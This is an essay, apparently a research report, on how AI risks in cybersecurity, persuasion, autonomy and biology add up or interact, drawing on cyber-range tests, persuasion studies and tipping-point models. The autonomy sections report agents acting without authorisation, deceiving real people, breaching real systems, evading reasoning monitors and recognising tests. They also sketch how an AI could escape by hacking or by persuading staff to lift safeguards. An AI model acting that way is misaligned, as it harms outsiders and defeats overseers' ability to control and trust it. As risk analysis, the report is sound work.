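Cybersecurity has the most realistic tests, because an AI system can attack a simulated network from start to finish without endangering anyone. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all 32, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5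 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Mythos Preview did not complete another AISI simulation, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial plants. AISI cautions against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median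 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The success rate went from zero to 100% in one generation of models, in the roughly eight weeks between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A test that counts only complete success exaggerates such steps in the risk curve. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each required stage. An AI system with a 95% chance at each of 32 steps would finish only 19% of the time, while one with a 99% chance at each step would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can produce a sudden change in the overall result.

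A broader test of the same two generations shows a less abrupt rise. The security firm Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra later found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems but still solved none of the 15 hardest challenges.

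The Zero Energy result has several other limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it. AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version.

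Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of security staff in the simulation is therefore little reassurance for organisations with weak defences and nobody watching the network.

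Criminals and governments already use AI for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand payment. That November, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Both cases did far less damage than Karnofsky had in mind, but they suggest that harm in cybersecurity starts small and grows, as it would if there were many danger points of different sizes.

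Defenders benefit from the same abilities. In a set of research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding more flaws makes the world safer only if someone repairs them before an attacker uses them.

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly over the same period. In December 2025, it warned that coming models might reach High for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores on a set of hacking exercises had climbed from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI first rated a model High in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour AISI saw in Zero Energy,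 where the models tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, supports the Critical rating.

AISI tracks the speed of progress using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the newest models were starting to exceed what AISI's tasks could measure.

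At this speed, even large uncertainty about how capable AI must be to become dangerous changes the expected date only a little. Suppose experts disagree by a factor of eight about the length of the cyber tasks that AI must be able to handle before severe harm becomes a real possibility. That gap is three doublings, which would take about 14 months at the February rate.

Company safeguards may not provide much extra time either, because anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly.

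The tests suggest that AI can now take over many ordinary networks if nobody is actively defending them. They don't show that it can match the best intelligence services, as Karnofsky's danger point requires, or beat skilled defenders. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about these two abilities.

### Persuasion

AI is clearly better than human experts at persuading people in short text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

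The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

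| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. It disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as a human's and at a human's speed.

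AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from supplying more information. Without limits, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it had to write at human speed. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

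But the effects faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

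In these experiments, AI has almost certainly reached Karnofsky's candidate danger point of changing far more minds per dollar than professional campaigners can. The study paid canvassers £140 an hour, while an AI conversation costs very little. But this doesn't show that severe harm is now a real possibility. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who talked for a median of 14 minutes, which a campaign would struggle to get most voters to do. A campaign's opponents could also use AI, and a swing of two points several months later might not decide anything.

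This gap between ability and harm helps explain why persuasion has no agreed danger point. A pandemic or a power cut is plainly harmful, but changing someone's mind may be good, bad or neither. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals, or could concentrate influence in the hands of whoever controls the best models.

Company policies reflect this uncertainty. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a capability level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks in April 2025.

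These experiments haven't tested the extreme case, in which an AI system talks a company's employees into lifting its safeguards. The participants didn't know their persuaders and had little at stake. An employee who knows that an AI system might try to manipulate her could be much harder to persuade. But she might also talk to it every day for months, and nobody knows how repeated conversations would affect her.

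### Autonomy

For autonomy, researchers need to know both whether an AI system could do serious damage without human direction and whether it would. In biology, cybersecurity and persuasion, the intent to cause harm usually comes from a person. An AI system that could gather money and computing power by itself but never tried to would be much less dangerous than one that sometimes did.

Time horizons give a rough idea of the first part, because a system that can work alone for longer can get further before anyone steps in. METR, a research organisation, measures them for software work, but its tests have hit the same kind of ceiling as AISI's cyber tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, the test can show only that its ability is above the range the test measures, so the estimates that matter most, those for the most capable models, are the least reliable.

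Evidence about how AI systems tend to behave became more worrying during 2026. In December 2025, AISI had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and none of the models it tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Eight months later, AISI reported that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted without authorisation during one of its own cyber tests and tried to deceive real people in organisations (RANE, 2026).

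Agents under test also reached a real organisation's systems in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach their targets through software or services that the targets rely on.

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions in ways that affect outsiders, but not that they can keep running and gathering resources for long after people try to stop them, which is closer to what a severe loss of control would require. The incidents also happened during cyber tests, where the agents' task was to attack something, so an agent doing office work might behave quite differently.

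Tests of this tendency are also becoming harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Mowshowitz highlights OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe such abilities as a major challenge for safety testing in practice. They also list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control among what researchers still need to define.

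Automated AI research is the part of this domain with declared levels. In July 2026, OpenAI said that no GPT-5.6 model reached High for AI self-improvement, its category for models that can contribute to improving AI systems. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI released to the public. The lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach it. According to Infobae, before using Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

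Anterola and colleagues propose a limit for AI research that an auditor would apply by choosing a measure of AI progress, working out its normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They think this could cover what all three main companies are trying to limit. However, a break in a trend is easier to recognise in hindsight. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's cyber trend, its researchers couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

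The danger point for autonomy is probably more uncertain than those for cybersecurity and biology. Researchers can at least describe what a successful cyberattack or a completed laboratory project looks like. They have no comparable test for when people could no longer stop an AI system, and they could not safely run a full version of such a test.

### The order of the declared levels

The table uses OpenAI's ratings because its framework applies the same two names across domains. The dates show when OpenAI's trigger thresholds took effect, and the danger points may come in a different order. Biology was first largely because OpenAI chose to act before it had firm evidence. Cybersecurity came later, with much stronger evidence. Persuasion has no date, although AI's advantage over human experts at persuading people is well documented.

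| Order | Domain | Level declared by OpenAI | Main evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | High, July 2025 | In a trial of 153 novices, 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without it | Very wide: the trial was small and used mid-2025 models |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | High, February 2026; Critical, September 2026 | Two models took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 23 completed runs | Moderate: no test against skilled human defenders |
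| 3 | Autonomy | High for AI self-improvement, November 2026 (first publicly released model) | Agents under test acted without authorisation against real organisations | Very wide: no agreed test for loss of control, and models increasingly recognise tests |
| None | Persuasion | None | AI moved opinions further than elite debaters and raised over three times as much extra money as canvassers | Narrow for ability in short text conversations, very wide for harm |

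## What happens if the danger points are linked?

Adding up the risk from each domain separately ignores any links between their danger points. Danger points can share a cause, as when a gain in general capability makes a model better at biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy at once. They can also interact, so that passing one brings another nearer or makes its harm worse.

A shared cause makes several domains more likely to become dangerous together, but doesn't change the total risk curve. Interaction between domains does change the curve, and if it is strong enough, it can turn a smooth rise into a single jump.

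### How closely AI abilities rise together

AI companies mostly build general models rather than a separate one for each domain, so better reasoning can help a model with both laboratory advice and attack code. Researchers study this by correlating many models' scores on different benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

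Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. A model's score in one subject is therefore a fairly good guide to its scores in others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. For comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the typical figure for tests of human intelligence.

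These correlations are high partly because they compare models released years apart, which Epoch AI points out differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary are likewise closely correlated among children of all ages, but much less so within one school class. The inflated correlations are still useful for the total risk curve, because they show that years of progress have raised most abilities together. They are less useful for predicting whether the next release will raise all of them.

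Evidence from models released close together suggests that abilities are more uneven. Krakauer grouped models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variation. Among four models released after companies began training models to reason step by step, one factor explained only 64%, though Krakauer treats this fall as provisional because the group is so small. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions, but some of his correlations may rest on as few as five models.

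Other studies find smaller departures from a single general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, much weaker pattern, in which some models are relatively good at tasks that require many actions in a row but poor at vision and perhaps mathematics. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor, but reports one pair of benchmarks on which models that did better on common-sense questions tended to do worse on factual accuracy. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities, mainly because they tested different models on limited sets of benchmarks.

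Most of these benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they measure the four domains only indirectly. The domains look less closely linked. OpenAI's GPT-6 generation improved greatly in cybersecurity, while SecureBio found mixed changes in biology.

Abilities that rise together can still rise at different rates. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against a single index of general capability, and each benchmark follows its own S-shaped curve. Where a curve is steep, a small rise in general capability produces a large gain in the score. A single release could therefore cross most of the dangerous range in one domain and very little of it in another.

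### What a shared cause changes

Suppose each of four domains has a 5% chance of a catastrophe next year, and each catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion whether or not the catastrophes are linked, but links change how likely they are to happen together.

| Relationship | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of two or more | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 5% | 5% | $20 billion |
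| They are independent | 18.5% | 1.4% | $20 billion |
| They never coincide | 20% | 0% | $20 billion |

If the four catastrophes are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them in a year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.815, which leaves the 18.5% chance of at least one. The chance of all four in one year is only 1 in 160,000. If the catastrophes always coincide, the chance of a year without any rises to 95%, but any year with a catastrophe has all four and costs $400 billion.

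If society could recover from one disaster but not from four at once, it is hard to argue that a shared cause makes the world safer, even though it lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about where the danger points lie. People may have misjudged all four for the same reason, perhaps because they overestimated how well institutions can respond to any emergency. In the earlier four-domain example, the expected harm at a capability of 50 is 22.2 units whether or not the errors are related. But the chance that AI has passed all four danger points at that capability rises from 0.3% if the errors are independent to 4.8% if they are perfectly correlated, meaning that every danger point is off by the same number of standard deviations.

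Shared errors also make it easier for a single finding to undo a smooth curve. If the errors are independent, a study that locates the cybersecurity danger point removes only the uncertainty about cybersecurity, and the other three domains still smooth the total. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the same study also reveals the other three danger points, and the total rises in steps again.

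A shared cause also affects how quickly risk grows from one release to the next. In the worked example, a model that raises every ability from 50 to 70 adds about 50 units of expected harm in one release. If four successive models each raised only one, different ability from 50 to 70, the total would be the same, but the releases would add about 1 unit for cybersecurity, 4 for persuasion, 27 for biology and 18 for autonomy. Uneven progress would therefore give people more chances to stop and assess the risk, although the biology release would still add a large amount at once.

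### When passing one danger point affects another

Automated AI research is the most far-reaching possible link between the danger points, because it could speed up progress in every domain. But speed alone would only change how fast the world moves along the curve of risk against capability, not the curve itself.

Suppose capability in the worked example rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 70, where automated research begins, and by 40 points a year after that. The rise from 70 to 90 still adds about 25 units of expected harm, but it takes six months instead of two years. A chart of risk against time would therefore steepen suddenly when capability reaches 70, even though the risk at each level of capability is unchanged.

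Faster progress could also lower the danger points, because it leaves society less time to improve its defences. Severe harm would then become possible at a lower level of capability, and the curve would rise earlier.

The order of the danger points matters too. In the worked example, the best guess puts autonomy last, so it can't bring forward the other dangers, which will already have arrived. But the guesses are uncertain, and if their errors are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that autonomy's danger point comes before biology's. Automated research could then bring the biological danger forward.

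The link from cybersecurity to autonomy is more direct. An AI system that can break into computers could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, steal computing power or disable the software that monitors it. The agents that reached real organisations' systems during tests in 2026 had already used hacking skills to act beyond their instructions. A system could also gain autonomy through persuasion, by talking employees into giving it more access.

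A simple example shows how a link bunches the steps. Suppose cybersecurity's danger point has a mean of 50, autonomy's has a mean of 70, and each domain would add 50 units of harm. Without a link, the two danger points are independent. Now suppose that a system can escape human control if and only if it can break into computers. Both domains then become dangerous at the cybersecurity danger point, wherever that lies. The table shows the largest increase in expected harm from a one-point rise in capability.

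| Uncertainty about each danger point | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 10 | 2.4 units | 4.0 units |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 9.9 units | 19.7 units |
| None | 50 units | 100 units |

With wide uncertainty, the linked curve is steeper but still smooth. It is also higher, with expected harm of 84 units instead of 50 at a capability of 60. The actual harm, however, would arrive in one jump of 100 units rather than two jumps of 50. A real link would probably be weaker than this one, since an escaped system would also need money, computing power and a way to avoid notice.

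Interaction between domains can also increase harm without moving any danger point. A cyberattack that disabled hospitals during a pandemic would kill more people than the same attack in a normal year. The sum therefore needs an extra term for each pair of domains, equal to the additional harm if both catastrophes happen multiplied by the probability that both do.

A shared cause can raise expected harm when the harms make each other worse, because it makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 5% chance of happening and would each cost $100 billion, with a further $200 billion in damage if both happen. The extra damage adds $0.5 billion to an expected harm of $10 billion if the catastrophes are independent, but $10 billion if they always coincide.

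Some links reduce risk. For example, a frightening cyberattack might persuade governments to tighten biological controls before anyone used AI to build a weapon. An estimate that included only the harmful links would be too high.

### How a small link can set off a cascade

A hundred evenly spaced danger points would normally produce a nearly smooth curve. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* how interaction can make an equally even spread behave very differently.

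He imagined a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each person has a threshold, the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before they join. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person starts and brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is one needed to see two rioters instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer who knew the average, or even had a rough chart of all the thresholds, could not tell whether there would be one rioter or a hundred.

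People in Granovetter's crowd react only to one another, while AI danger points also depend on capability. A small model can combine the two effects. It has 100 danger points, at capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and passing any one of them lowers the capability needed to reach each remaining one by a fixed amount.

| Amount by which each passed danger point brings the rest nearer | Capability at which AI passes the last one |
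|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 50.5 |
| 0.9 points | 10.9 |
| 1 point | 1 |

With a link of half a point, risk rises twice as fast but still evenly. With a link of one full point, passing the first danger point brings AI to the second, which brings it to the third, so risk jumps to its full total at once. This cascade happens whenever the link is at least as large as the gap between danger points. A smaller link only makes risk rise faster.

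This model could apply within cybersecurity, where the many kinds of target seemed to give a strong reason to expect harm to rise gradually. Breaking into one company can yield passwords for another, and tampering with one widely used piece of software can open thousands of networks at once. If such effects are strong, harm could rise much more abruptly than the variety of targets suggests.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether or where a cascade will start should still draw a smooth curve of expected harm. But a real cascade would leave little time for small harms to serve as warnings.

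### Ecosystems as a test

Ecologists have faced a similar problem. Lakes, forests and grasslands can each pass a tipping point, beyond which they change rapidly and may not recover. Ecologists have asked whether many local tipping points add up to a single tipping point for all life on land.

Brook, Ellis and colleagues argue in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013) that it probably doesn't. They think a global tipping pattern is more likely if the same pressure acts everywhere, if ecosystems respond to it at the same level, or if strong connections carry a change from one continent to another. They examined climate change, land use, habitat fragmentation and species loss, and concluded that none of them met these criteria.

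Some models suggest that the Amazon rainforest could turn into drier savanna at 3–4°C of warming. But temperature and rainfall will change by different amounts in different places, and ecosystems vary in how much they can tolerate. Oceans and mountains also limit the spread of damage. Brook and colleagues therefore expect global change to proceed at a fairly constant rate, which is a stricter idea of smoothness than a curve without large steps.

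They also give examples of what strong links can do. Intensive farming in the western United States fed growing numbers of migrating snow geese, which then damaged Arctic ecosystems. About 200 million years ago, coral reefs appear to have vanished suddenly worldwide, probably because a huge release of carbon dioxide put these similar ecosystems under the same pressure by making the oceans warmer and more acidic.

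In the same issue of the journal, Lenton and Williams (2013) agree in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* that past global tipping points were rare and did not begin in the local dynamics of weakly connected ecosystems. But they trace those tipping points to processes that link the whole planet, and add that evolutionary innovations have also triggered global transformations. Their argument is largely consistent with Brook and colleagues' point about local ecosystems, though it suggests that looking at each ecosystem separately could miss the main source of abrupt change.

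AI meets the conditions for smoothness less well than ecosystems do. A company can release the same model around the world in a day, so the pressure it creates is far more uniform than pressure from rainfall or land use. The responses still vary, because domains, countries and organisations have different weaknesses. Connections between domains may be strong in a few cases, and automated AI research could affect all the domains at once, somewhat like the planet-wide processes that Lenton and Williams describe. Differences also average out far less across four domains than across thousands of ecosystems.

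### What climate economists found

Climate economists have estimated the effects of interacting tipping points, often using the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This roughly corresponds to the slope of the total risk curve, because it measures the harm added by a small further step.

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) modelled five tipping points, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation that carries heat northwards. Without tipping points, its social cost of carbon was $15 a tonne. More realistic assumptions about how people weigh risk and the future raised this to $36, and adding the five interacting tipping points raised it to $116. Without the interactions, the cost was $109, so they accounted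 for very little of the increase.

In particular simulated futures, the social cost of carbon changes abruptly in ways the average does not show. Passing a tipping point usually lowers the cost, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that damage. But the order matters, as it does with automated AI research and biology. If the Greenland ice sheet tips first, the cost jumps, because the Atlantic circulation is then more likely to collapse and preventing that becomes more urgent. If the circulation collapses first, the cost falls sharply.

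*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier models of eight tipping points. Modelled together, they raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5%. Modelling each one separately and adding up the results gave the same figure, because interactions that raised the cost cancelled out interactions that lowered it. For the six tipping points that caused net economic losses, the increase was 28.9% when they were modelled together and 27.6% when separate results were added up.

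These results suggest that simple addition can work well even when the parts interact, but they don't rule out extreme outcomes. Across the full range of assumptions that Dietz and colleagues tested, tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon in about 10% of simulations. Their model also leaves out some tipping points and interactions, and in a later reply to critics they described their estimates as a probable lower bound. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumed damages are the most debatable part of their model.

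In a more recent study, *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026) modelled nine parts of the climate system and found that the links between them matter most at high levels of warming. They represented each uncertain threshold with an S-shaped curve, much like those in the worked example, and let the state of one part change the odds of others tipping. Overall, the interactions made the climate less stable, most noticeably after 2100 and in the scenarios with the highest emissions. If AI behaves similarly, the links could look harmless while few danger points have been passed and become important as more are passed.

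Climate change may give people more time to respond than AI would. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the moment a change becomes committed from the time it takes to happen. It cites estimates that warming of about 2.8°C would eventually raise the sea by some 6.4 metres, but only about 0.6 metres by 2100. A delay like this can leave time to intervene. Building a biological weapon would also take time, but an AI system could start breaking into networks the day it gained the skill.

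### Which links break the smooth curve

If the danger points share a cause, total risk still rises smoothly as long as the harms simply add. A shared cause makes joint catastrophes more likely and means that one discovery could make the estimates for every domain more precise, but it doesn't by itself create a sudden jump in total risk. When links between danger points worsen the harm, total risk usually still rises smoothly, provided that the chance of passing both points rises gradually. These links add most of their risk late, when AI has probably passed several danger points.

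Linking two domains can merge their steps into one. Whether this breaks the curve depends on how much harm the two domains contain and how precisely people know where the merged step lies. In the worked example, autonomy makes up 40 of the 100 units and cybersecurity 10, so merging them would leave half the risk in the other domains. Merging autonomy with biology would put 80 units in one step.

Links between danger points are most likely to make total risk jump suddenly if they are strong, start early and affect many domains. Automated AI research could become such a link if it arrived before the other danger points and outpaced society's defences. A chain of compromised software could cause a similar jump within cybersecurity. Defensive uses of AI could weaken both links.

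Estimating how strong the links are would require different forecasts from those companies usually make. Climate scientists have asked experts how much one tipping event changes the odds of another. Bara and colleagues report that experts judged the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet would multiply the probability of Greenland tipping by a factor of between one and two. Forecasters could similarly estimate the chance that people lose control of an AI system, first assuming that AI can defeat skilled network defenders and then assuming that it can't. A large difference between the two estimates would be evidence that adding up the domains separately gives the wrong curve.

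## Can the total risk be measured?

Nobody can yet measure the total precisely. Researchers have put a rough dollar figure on what AI adds to cybercrime, but there seems to be no comparable figure for biology, persuasion or autonomy. A range for the total is possible, but it is very wide, mostly because of the domains with the least data.

### Adding up the routes to harm

Within one domain, researchers usually estimate expected harm one route at a time. A route is a particular way of causing harm, such as stealing passwords with fake emails. For each route, they apply the earlier three-factor formula twice, once for a world with AI and once for a world without it. The sum of the differences across all routes is their estimate of the harm that AI adds.

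Anterola and colleagues apply this method to cybersecurity. Their baseline for a world without AI is about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a UK survey of businesses, a US survey of individuals and worldwide cybersecurity spending. It excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI's figure for 2024 was much lower, at $16.6 billion, but it covers only reported losses.

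Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten routes, then estimate how many more attacks there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows three of the routes.

| Route | Attempts a year without AI | Success rate | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
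| Stealing passwords with fake messages | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransom attacks on large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | About 1 | 0.2% | About $7 million |

The ten routes together add $67.9 billion a year, but nearly every number behind this total is a guess. Anterola and colleagues call their parameters "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates, and they chose the baseline values so that the ten routes would add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's six complete takeovers in ten runs of AISI's simulated company network. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question.

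The model also omits some effects that would raise the total and others that would lower it. It counts only extra attempts, although existing criminals can use AI too. If the 80 million existing password attacks also succeeded 12% of the time, they would add $16 billion. The model also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against simple, high-volume attacks, which make up 73% of their total. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

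Running the risk model for different AI systems gives a few points on a risk curve for cybersecurity. The added harm is about $49.9 billion a year for systems that never completed the simulated network, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed it in two runs out of ten, and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. The rise looks gentle only because all three totals include the same harm from simple attacks, almost $50 billion a year. The risk model attributes that harm to AI without tying it to any level of capability, so it can't show whether the harm arrived gradually or suddenly.

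### How much depends on access

Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for each kind of release, to account for who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's service and 2 for downloadable weights. The table shows the added harm per year for three values of the cybercrime baseline.

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
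|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

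Access matters much more here than the size of the baseline. Moving from downloadable weights to vetted access cuts the harm more than 400-fold, while the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. But the multipliers are guesses too. For vetted access, they range from 0.1% for the least skilled attackers to 9% for the most skilled, which is higher because a state could pose as a legitimate customer. Nobody has measured how often vetting fails.

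For comparison, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from SB-53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. The law applies that figure to a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to an annual total. To bring the annual total below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

They strongly defend only one result, that public access adds more than $1 billion a year. This seems fairly safe within their model, since about $3.7 billion would remain even with the lowest baseline and with defensive AI cancelling all the simple attacks. The claim still depends on their guesses about how many extra attacks AI causes, but those guesses would have to be several times too high for the figure to fall below $1 billion.

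### From expected harm to shared floors

Anterola and colleagues built the model to help set floors, which are minimum trigger thresholds that every company would share, though a company could still choose a stricter one. They propose a series of floors for cybersecurity. The lowest would apply once a model completed AISI's 32-step network. Higher floors would apply when a model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and when it could carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target.

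The test has to set how much computing the model may use, because a model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

To stop one lucky run from triggering the lowest floor, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with their method, a single success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so one lucky run would still trigger it. Requiring several successes would work better.

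The lowest floor does not depend on the estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it is based on the shift from models that never finish the attack to models that sometimes do. Their work therefore supports a capability threshold more than a limit on expected harm. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed the lowest floor by April 2026, so only the higher floors matter for the newest models.

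### Why biology has no number

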